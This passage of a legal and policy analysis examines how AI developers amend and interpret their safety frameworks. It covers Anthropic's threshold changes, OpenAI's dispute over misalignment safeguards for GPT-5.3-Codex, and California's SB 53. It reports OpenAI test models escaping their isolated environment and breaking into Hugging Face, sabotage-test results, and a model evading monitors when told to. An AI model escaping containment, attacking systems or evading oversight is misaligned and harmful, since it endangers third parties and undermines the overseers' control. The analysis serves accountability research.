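| Amendment | Web page | Changelog | Redline listed for that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1: next level | Calls the updates "minor" and omits the dropped promise | Records the decision and the reason | No |
| Version 2.2: insiders | Calls the revision "minor" and describes the change | Describes the change and gives detailed reasons | Yes |
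| Version 3.3: novel weapons | Gives the aim of the revision, but neither the old words nor the new ones | Gives the same short description | Yes |

The stated aim of version 3.3 was "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader cannot tell from this whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach.

### The law of one-sided changes

In American contract law, a promise is illusory if its terms leave the promisor free not to perform. "Larkfield will withhold the model unless it decides otherwise" commits Larkfield to nothing. A promise can also be illusory if the promisor keeps the power to change it. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas held that the video rental company's promise to arbitrate disputes was illusory because Blockbuster could change its online terms at any time, with immediate effect on posting, and nothing stopped it from applying a change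 to a dispute that had already arisen.

The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *In re Halliburton* (2002). Halliburton could also amend its arbitration programme for employees, but no amendment applied to a dispute that the company already knew about. It could end the programme only after ten days' notice, and ending it did not affect disputes that had arisen before then. The court enforced the programme because these limits prevented the company from changing the rules to escape a particular dispute.

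A change to a contract also generally requires the other party's agreement, and people cannot agree to a change they don't know about. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including added charges and an arbitration clause. A federal appeals court held that a customer had no duty to keep checking the site for changes. The judges pointed out that without notice he would have had to compare every word of the new contract with the old one.

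An employer's announced policy is closer to a safety framework than a telephone contract is. In 1986, Pacific Bell promised its managers job security for as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In 1991, it announced that the policy would end the following year. The California Supreme Court upheld this in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned.

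The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, applied a similar idea without relying on contract law. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, had told customers that it would not sell or rent their personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, and then revised its privacy policy to permit this. In 2004 the agency alleged that the company had deceived customers by breaking the first policy and by failing to give them the notice of changes it had promised. It also alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was in itself an unfair practice.

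Gateway settled. It agreed not to share the earlier information without customers' express consent, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned by renting it out. The company could still write a different privacy policy for future customers. No court ruled on the agency's theory, so the case is better evidence of what the agency will challenge than of what the law forbids.

### What carries over to a public promise

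Most of this law would not give a member of the public a claim against an AI developer. The public has usually given nothing in return for the promise and accepted no offer, so there is no contract to enforce. Requiring the public's assent to changes would not work either, because nobody can agree on everyone's behalf, and a company that needed everybody's consent could never correct a mistake. A manager at Pacific Bell who disliked the new terms could look for another job, but people who might die in a pandemic caused by a stolen model have no such choice, whether or not they are customers.

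*Gateway Learning* comes closer because consumer protection law does not require a contract. If a developer advertised that its models met a certain safety standard and then quietly weakened the standard, a regulator might argue that it had misled customers. The regulator would have to show that the statement was likely to matter to customers' decisions. The agency's theory of unfairness fits less well, because Gateway's customers had handed over something they could not take back, and the agency could restore their choice by requiring consent. A threshold commitment involves no such exchange with most of the people it protects.

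Two ideas still apply. Notice should let people find the change without comparing two documents word by word (*Douglas*), and new terms should govern future cases but not existing ones (*Halliburton* and *Gateway*). For an AI developer, an existing case is a model it has already trained or begun to test. A company that started testing a model under one condition and released it under an easier one has done something similar to what Gateway did.

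The comparison is imperfect because customers still have an interest in an old privacy promise, whereas an old safety threshold can become useless or even harmful. If a developer learns that a test misses a serious danger, it would be foolish to use that test on one more model just to be consistent. Any ban on applying new terms to existing models therefore needs an exception for stricter terms.

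The doctrine of illusory promises also suggests a check for any threshold. An outsider can ask what the company would be unable to do tomorrow if its board were willing to amend the policy today. If the answer is "nothing", only the embarrassment of changing the commitment restrains the company, so outsiders have to be able to notice the change.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is for the company to list every duty that an amendment ends or relaxes, with the old wording, the new wording and the reason, in the same announcement as the additions. This list would go further than the justification that California's SB 53 requires for material changes. It would also be easier to use than a redline, which marks trivial edits and deleted duties in the same way. For version 3.3, the list would have shown "significantly help" and "functionally substitute" side by side on the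 web page.

The list would be easy to compile for a small amendment but laborious for a rewrite like version 3.0, which reorganised the whole policy. People could also disagree about what counts as a removal. Anthropic might have argued that it replaced the promise about level 4 with a better one, so the rule should require the company to list replacements too. A prominent list of abandoned duties would attract criticism even when the changes were sensible, and might discourage a company from removing obsolete provisions. Listing removed security rules could also help thieves find weaknesses, though Anthropic already accepted some of that risk when it published the insider exclusion.

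Companies could also give notice before a change takes effect. Anthropic's promise to do so has become slightly looser. In versions 2.1 and 2.2, it promised to publish a new text before any changes took effect, but in version 3.4 it promises only to publish it "prior to or on its effective date". Under a rule requiring thirty days' notice, the insider amendment of 14 May 2025 would not have applied to the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or wait until 13 June. The other two amendments would still have taken effect in time: version 2.1 on 30 April, three weeks before the release, and version 3.3 on 25 June, seven weeks before the Risk Report.

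A notice period delays changes, which matters most when a company has discovered a danger and wants to tighten its rules. The delay should therefore apply only to changes that loosen a requirement, and a company should treat mixed or doubtful changes as loosening. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to wait before using the new weapons threshold, even though the change also made the wording clearer. Thirty days of public argument could also cost a company sales or let a rival release first. Unless a regulator or another outsider can object, the company might hear the criticism and go ahead anyway.

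The strictest rule would bar a company from applying a looser threshold, or looser safeguards, to a model it is already assessing. The rule has to apply to each model separately, because some model is nearly always under assessment and a general freeze on amendments could last forever. The company could adopt new wording at any time, but would judge models already under assessment by the old wording. An assessment should also start with an event that leaves a dated record, such as the first scored test. Otherwise, a company could postpone the official start until it had made the amendment.

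This would sometimes make a company apply a test it knew was bad. If the answers to Larkfield's laboratory exam leaked into its training data, a high score might block a harmless model for months. An exception could let the company use a replacement test if it published the old test's result and an outside body agreed that the old test had failed. That would add the expense of testing twice and the trouble of finding a suitable body. There is some precedent for revisiting an old judgement in public. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its February assessment of its models' risk from "very low" to "low" after discovering that filters against biological misuse had not been running on its contractors' platforms.

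A bar on amendments could also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. GovAI argued about version 3.0 that it is better "to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed". A company that cannot openly amend an inconvenient threshold may instead read it narrowly and leave no changelog entry. The exception should therefore be usable in practice, and the company should have to publish how it applied the old wording to the model in question.

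## The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

Unlike Anthropic, which changed the wording of its policy shortly before it had to apply it, OpenAI kept its wording and explained in February 2026 what it had meant. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

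California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A year earlier, the dispute would have been over a voluntary promise. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the case could become the first test of the law.

### The disputed row

In OpenAI's published table of thresholds, the row for High cybersecurity has two paragraphs on risk. The first is about people using the model to carry out more cyberattacks. In the second, which begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", OpenAI warns that models able to bypass its technical controls "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

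One entry in the safeguards column reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment [appendix reference] for large-scale internal deployment". The column does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI gave its interpretation in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous", the company wrote. It said the wording could suggest that every model with a High rating needed the safeguards for internal use, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". Its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

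OpenAI disclosed its reading of the rules, with a date and an explanation, but only on the day it released the model, so outsiders had no chance to object first. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

### The case for each reading

The critics' reading relies first on the placement of "in conjunction with". The phrase is part of the description of a danger, and the entry that requires the safeguards has no such condition. When OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it wrote the limit into the entry itself, as it did with "for large-scale internal deployment".

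The critics have a better argument in the appendix, which lists several claims that OpenAI could use to show that it has met the High standard against misalignment. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the company could support with tests showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, this option would be almost useless, because only models with long-range autonomy would need it, and they could not use it. Lawyers generally prefer a reading that gives every provision some effect.

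The critics can also appeal to the purpose of the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound" on what a model can do. A company that expects its tests to miss abilities has good reason to protect against a skilled hacking model before proving that the model can act alone.

OpenAI's best textual argument is that the framework ties safeguards to risks. A model with a High rating needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". In the cybersecurity row, misalignment safeguards most obviously address the risk in the second paragraph, which arises only together with long-range autonomy. If the model lacks that ability, there is no such risk to minimise.

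A second table in the framework gives this reading some support. It lists long-range autonomy as a capability OpenAI is still studying. The "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High or Critical capability in one of the main categories. This suggests that the drafters thought the danger came from the two abilities together. OpenAI's reading also makes practical sense. A model that cannot carry out a long plan is less likely to succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging its research, and heavy controls on such a model would slow useful work.

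The critics' reading fits the text better, mainly because of the appendix. But OpenAI's reading is not absurd, since it explains why the company mentioned autonomy in that row at all. In practice, the two readings differ most when nobody can measure long-range autonomy well:

| What OpenAI knows about the model's long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests show that the model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
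| Good tests show that the model lacks it | OpenAI can meet the requirement by presenting the tests | No requirement |
| No good test exists | OpenAI must meet the requirement in another way | No requirement unless OpenAI judges that the model has it |

### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the last row of the table. OpenAI conceded that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". The company relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

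The company's definition of long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without human direction, tricking people if necessary. The evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could do this was mixed. It completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress after tens of hours of analysis. However, the security company Irregular reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

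Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly. But the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's case for leaving out the safeguards was largely such an argument. However, Apollo's tests used short tasks in which the model was told to sabotage another model, and they did not show whether it could hide the sabotage.

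OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but rated it High because it "cannot rule out the possibility". For autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability and treated the condition as unmet. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

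OpenAI could also have argued that it never determined that the model was High. The chief executive, Sam Altman, made that harder by writing on X that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", so the remaining question was which safeguards those were.

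On the critics' reading, OpenAI would probably have had to limit its own use of the model until it had better safeguards. It was monitoring its employees' use, but it reviewed the activity afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. The disputed entry would not by itself have blocked the public release, because it covers only large-scale use inside the company.

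### Reading unclear words against their author

Contract law settles some disputes of this kind through *contra proferentem* (Latin for "against the one who puts forward"). When a term has more than one reasonable meaning, the preferred meaning is generally the one that "operates against the party who supplies the words", according to Section 206 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law.

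The official commentary gives three reasons. A drafter is likely to protect its own interests more carefully than the other side's. It is also more likely to know where the wording is uncertain, and it may even leave a term obscure on purpose and decide later which meaning to assert. The rule removes the benefit of doing this without requiring proof of bad faith.

Courts apply the doctrine most strongly to insurance policies, because the insurer writes the policy and the customer usually can only accept or refuse it. They also apply it to other standard forms. In *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995), customers of a brokerage firm had signed its standard agreement, which required arbitration of disputes and said that New York law applied. New York did not let arbitrators award punitive damages. The US Supreme Court let the customers keep the punitive damages the arbitrators had awarded,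 partly because the firm had drafted an ambiguous document and could not claim the benefit of the doubt.

Courts usually apply *contra proferentem* only as a last resort. The Supreme Court emphasised this in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), in which an employee wanted to bring a claim on behalf of many colleagues whose tax records his employer had disclosed to a fraudster. The employer's arbitration agreement did not clearly allow group claims. A lower court read the ambiguity against the employer, but the Supreme Court reversed. It explained that the doctrine assigns the loss when a court cannot determine what the parties agreed to, so applying it could not establish that the employer had consented to group arbitration, as federal arbitration law requires.

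The doctrine is also weaker between sophisticated parties. In *Eagle Leasing v. Hartford Fire Insurance* (1976), a federal appeals court declined to apply it in favor of a large company that paid six-figure premiums and had lawyers as capable as the insurer's. A customer like that can ask for clearer wording before signing, so the insurer is less to blame for ambiguous wording.

Supporters hope the rule will also teach drafters to write clearly, but Michelle Boardman, a scholar of insurance law, argued in *Contra Proferentem: The Allure of Ambiguous Boilerplate* (2006) that insurers often keep clauses that courts have read against them. Once judges have settled what a clause means, the insurer knows what it will cost and can set its prices accordingly. New wording might be clearer to customers, but it could bring new lawsuits with unknown results. Insurers therefore have reason to write for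 judges, while customers continue to misunderstand their policies.

### Applying the doctrine to the cybersecurity row

If OpenAI's framework were a contract, a court would first ask who wrote the words. OpenAI did, without having to negotiate them with anyone.

The court would then ask whether the row has more than one reasonable meaning. OpenAI called it ambiguous, while Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". If Calvin is right, OpenAI failed to do what it had promised, and the court would need no rule for resolving doubts. But if the court agreed with OpenAI, the company's critics could invoke *contra proferentem*, so OpenAI would have been safer arguing that the text clearly supported its own reading. Judges decide for themselves whether a text is ambiguous, so the court would not have to accept either side's description.

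The court would next try to resolve the doubt by reading the row together with the appendix, which favours the critics, and the table on long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI some help. It would have no earlier applications of the requirement to consider, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to get the rating. Drafts or emails from early 2025 could show what the writers intended, and would be much stronger evidence than a statement of intent written after the company knew which reading it needed.

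The court would turn to *contra proferentem* only if the two readings still seemed about equally good. It would then choose the critics' reading, and OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment before using the model on a large scale internally. The company could still try to show that the model lacked autonomy, but its evidence would have to meet the High standard.

### A promise to people who signed nothing

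The public has no contract with OpenAI, so a reader of the framework could not ask a court to apply the doctrine. Some of the reasons for the doctrine still apply. OpenAI chose the words, was best placed to notice the ambiguity and benefited from the reading it announced. Readers had even less influence over the text than an insurance customer, who can go to another company.

The exception for sophisticated parties is a poor fit here. It makes sense because an experienced customer can demand better wording before agreeing to it. The Midas Project and Encode have expert staff, but a watchdog that spots an unclear sentence may still be unable to change it.

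It can also be unclear which reading goes "against" a safety framework's author, which makes the doctrine harder to apply. A strict limit on a hacking model might protect the public from attackers while depriving defenders of a tool for finding weaknesses. In this case the choice was easier, because only one reading required a safeguard for internal use.

The next section of the *Restatement*, section 207, may be a closer match. Under it, courts generally prefer a reasonable meaning that serves the public interest, no matter who drafted the term. But a court would have to decide what the public interest was, and the section still assumes there is a promise or agreement to enforce.

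Boardman's criticism applies only in part. No court has settled the meaning of OpenAI's cybersecurity row, so the company had no legal certainty to protect by keeping it. But its note had a similar result, because anyone who read only the framework still saw a requirement without the condition that specialists knew about from the system card. Six months later, OpenAI had still not published the new version it promised.

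### Writing the rule into the framework

A company could avoid most of these legal difficulties by adopting a similar rule itself. Larkfield, for example, might add this clause:

> If a requirement has more than one reasonable meaning, Larkfield will follow the meaning that requires more protection until it publishes an amendment.

This rule would apply before a release, without a lawsuit and regardless of who had signed what. Once OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, it would have had to apply the safeguards or change the row openly. OpenAI had no such rule. Its framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision on whether an ambiguous case is covered, but not on what the safeguards column means. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions, and the board may reverse them.

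The clause would only stop a company from using the looser meaning first and correcting the text later. The company could still get out of a bad reading by amending the text whenever it had a good reason, so the clause is less restrictive than it looks. However, a company could reduce the clause's value by making the amendment on the day of the release. The clause would work better alongside a notice period or a ban on using looser terms for a model already under assessment.

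The clause shares weaknesses with the legal doctrine. A company could deny that the clause applied by insisting that its own reading was the only reasonable one. Critics could also invent strained readings and demand that the company follow the strictest. If this happened often, developers might promise less. The clause would also do little about vagueness, because a company can accept the stricter meaning of "long-range autonomy" and still conclude that its model lacks it. Larkfield would need a separate rule for missing evidence, such as treating an ability as present when the company has no reliable test for it.

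### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature passed SB 53 in 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the company must describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and manages risks from using its models internally. Those risks include a model getting around the company's oversight, which OpenAI's misalignment safeguards are also meant to address.

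A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It's also unclear whether a new interpretation counts as a modification. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification of what the framework already meant. If other companies can do the same, they can change what a requirement means without publishing the justification needed to change its wording.

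The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception applies only to statements, so it doesn't excuse a failure to comply.

This difference could matter to OpenAI if a court adopted the critics' reading and found that the company had used GPT-5.3-Codex widely among its staff without the required safeguards. OpenAI would have failed to comply, even if it had honestly misunderstood its own framework. But its statement that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" might still be lawful if the misunderstanding was reasonable.

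The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, which matters when outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally.

SB 53 has no rule for choosing between two readings of a framework. A judge might borrow *contra proferentem*, but OpenAI could answer that a state should not punish a company for breaking an unclear requirement. This objection is usually strong, because people need fair warning of what the law forbids, but it is weaker when the company wrote the requirement itself and could have clarified it at any time.

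Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the current version and describes it honestly. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition to the safeguards column before the release and published its reasons. This would have drawn criticism but removed most of the legal risk. The company has since publicly supported the law, although Fortune (2026) cited an expert's suggestion that this might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

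### What the attorney general has done

In February 2026, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. His office is not known to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

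In July, OpenAI's test models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) revisited the earlier doubts about the misalignment safeguards. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

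The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It can argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading without first proving which reading of the cybersecurity row is correct. The state had already said that the July attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local.

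Some private plaintiffs can also sue under unfair competition law. Four advocacy groups did so in November, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter an unfair practice. A watchdog that spends staff time responding to a developer's breach of its own framework might try the same argument, but a court would have to decide whether SB 53 allows such a suit, because the law leaves enforcement of its penalties to the attorney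 general.

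## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, July to December 2026

OpenAI and its critics had disagreed in February about what the company had to do once a model reached a threshold, but in July 2026 the question was whether a model had reached one. Several outside experts thought an OpenAI model had met the definition of Critical, the highest level in the company's framework, and OpenAI would not say whether it agreed. Six weeks later, OpenAI rated a different model, Astra, as Critical and released it two days afterwards.

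### From the breach to the release

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to the research model.

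Nolan (2026) reported the experts' views on 25 July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it looked "awfully like" the research model had met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several attacks on unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish a technical report when it finished.

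On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI described the work it had paused and said it would change its framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI published its review of the breach on 26 August, and none of the review's headings mentions the Critical threshold.

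OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI has been slower to publish its new framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". None of the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page announces a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing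 frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research to public release.

### What the definition requires

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition is that the model can find flaws that a system's makers don't yet know about and build working exploits for them, known as zero-day exploits. The strategy condition is that the model can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

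Most of the room for dispute is in the exploit condition:

| Phrase | Demanding reading | Easier reading |
|---|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" | The model can build exploits at every level, including the most severe | Exploits count whatever their severity |
| "many" | Dozens of different systems | Several |
| "hardened" | Specialists have protected the system against expert attackers | The system has good, up-to-date defences |
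| "real-world critical systems" | Systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as a power grid's controls | Also widely used software, such as a browser |
| "without human intervention" | Nobody helps at any stage | A person may set the task and supply the tools |

The phrase "of all severity levels" is ambiguous, while the others are mainly vague. Johnston conceded that it might require a more serious exploit than the models had used against Hugging Face, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. This stricter reading is better, because the phrase adds nothing on the looser one. The word "many" also helps OpenAI, since a breach of one company is weak evidence that a model could break into many critical systems.

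The critics have a stronger argument under the strategy condition, which mentions neither severity nor "many". Given a test to solve, the models devised an attack on another company that nobody had told them to target. OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, that the models combined known techniques without inventing a strategy, or that the definition covers what "a model" can do and two models took part. But it couldn't dismiss the result because it had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should use versions that almost never refuse, because the threshold is based on what a model can do without restraint.

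The breach was therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the research model had reached the Critical threshold, and it made that possibility hard to rule out.

OpenAI's evidence on Astra was more systematic. In expert-led assessments, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It gained full control of the operating system, which is the kind of severe result Johnston had in mind. It also found two unknown flaws while working on a set of 20 recent, serious vulnerabilities in browser software. OpenAI built this set because it worried that Astra, which scored 100% on an older benchmark, had already seen that benchmark's answers.

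This was strong evidence of severity but covered few kinds of system. OpenAI's announcement concluded that Astra met the threshold "all together", without specifying which condition it met or how many systems counted as "many". The company may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have interpreted "many" loosely. Outsiders agreed with the result, so they had little reason to ask for clarification. But without a stated interpretation, OpenAI could require a wider range of successful attacks before calling its next model Critical, and nobody could show that it had changed its standard.

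### Safeguards that OpenAI has "specified"

For a Critical model, OpenAI's table of thresholds requires only that the company "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a safeguard without putting it in place. Suppose Larkfield writes on Monday that it will train dangerous models only on computers with no internet connection, then resumes training on connected ones on Tuesday. It would have met the condition for ending the halt, even though the model is no safer.

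Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI prevents this outcome by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. A company that followed both provisions would stop, decide what safeguards it needed, put them in place and continue. But only the table mentions a halt, so a company in a hurry could treat the halt as finished once it had a plan. The framework also never describes the Critical standard, since its appendix covers only the High standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

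The original promise was stricter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) differs from the current version in both the definition and the response:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model can find and exploit flaws | "across all software projects" | In "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| What OpenAI needs before it continues | Mitigations in place by the time the model reaches Critical, strong enough to bring the remaining risk down to High | "Specified" safeguards to end the halt, and sufficient safeguards during development |
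| Safety research in the meantime | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned in the instruction to halt |

The new definition is easier to meet, since hardly any model could exploit flaws in all software. This change made the commitment stricter, while the new response made it looser. The 2025 changelog lists twelve key changes but mentions neither.

The 2023 version also included a worked example in which staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until mitigations are in place, and seeks an outside audit before any training that would make it Critical. In 2026, OpenAI announced the possibility of a Critical model only after it had Astra's test results.

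OpenAI changed neither the definition nor the required response between April 2025 and the designation, so the threshold did not move as Astra approached it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and its September announcement linked to OpenAI's page about the 2025 version. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It did not, and had to work out what a Critical model needed while already developing one.

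### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused a good deal of work, but never all development of Astra:

| Work | Length of the pause |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Began immediately after the breach. OpenAI restored a limited route "fairly quickly" and reviewed other work case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks |
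| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Began by 7 August. A "significant number" of workloads were still waiting on 18 August |
| Smaller experimental training runs | Some still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing throughout the hold on its largest run. It attributed the two-week pause to the breach, so the pause is not clear evidence of how OpenAI would apply the instruction to halt.

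Whether OpenAI followed that instruction depends on when the duty began. If it began with the designation on 1 September, no halt was required, because OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement. But the framework requires a halt when a model "reaches" the threshold, and Astra had its abilities before OpenAI announced them. If Astra was already Critical on 7 August, development should have stopped until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI may have specified them by 18 August, when it described stronger security requirements that it had defined and begun to apply. Outsiders cannot check whether it had, because the framework doesn't define the Critical standard.

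OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was certain. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, was proud that it was "erring on the side of caution". By release, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI disclosed in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. The company alone judged the remaining risk acceptable, and outsiders had two days to object between the designation and the release.

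### A determination that nobody has to make

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not give a capability level for the research model behind the breach. On 7 August, the company wrote that previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", had been rated High. It may have meant to include the research model, or only models it had released. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model "we are designating" as Critical, which leaves open whether an earlier model had the same abilities.

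The framework allows this silence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. The framework sets no deadline for that research, and the group decides when to request it for a model that may be near Critical. The usual procedure also applies before deployment, including when OpenAI deploys significant agents only internally, but the company could argue that a research model under test had not been deployed.

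Critics can dispute a company's wrong finding that a model is below the threshold, but they have nothing to refute if the company makes no finding. Without a finding, the company also never has to carry out the demanding response that the threshold requires. It does not need an unusual reading of "hardened" or "many", because it never has to apply those words.

### Four ways to require an answer

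A drafter could add a deadline, a duty to publish reasons, a presumption that the threshold is met until the company rules it out, or a list of events that trigger a review. Each would have worked differently in the summer of 2026:

| Clause | For the research model | For Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A decision within 14 days of credible evidence | Due by 8 August, counting from the experts' comments on 25 July | Due by 21 August, eleven days before the actual designation |
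| Published reasons | OpenAI explains which part of the definition the model did not meet | OpenAI explains which condition Astra met and how it read "many" |
| Presumption that the threshold is met | Development halts unless OpenAI can rule out Critical capability | Development halts from 7 August |
| Events that trigger a review | A review could have begun before the breach | The test results start the review |

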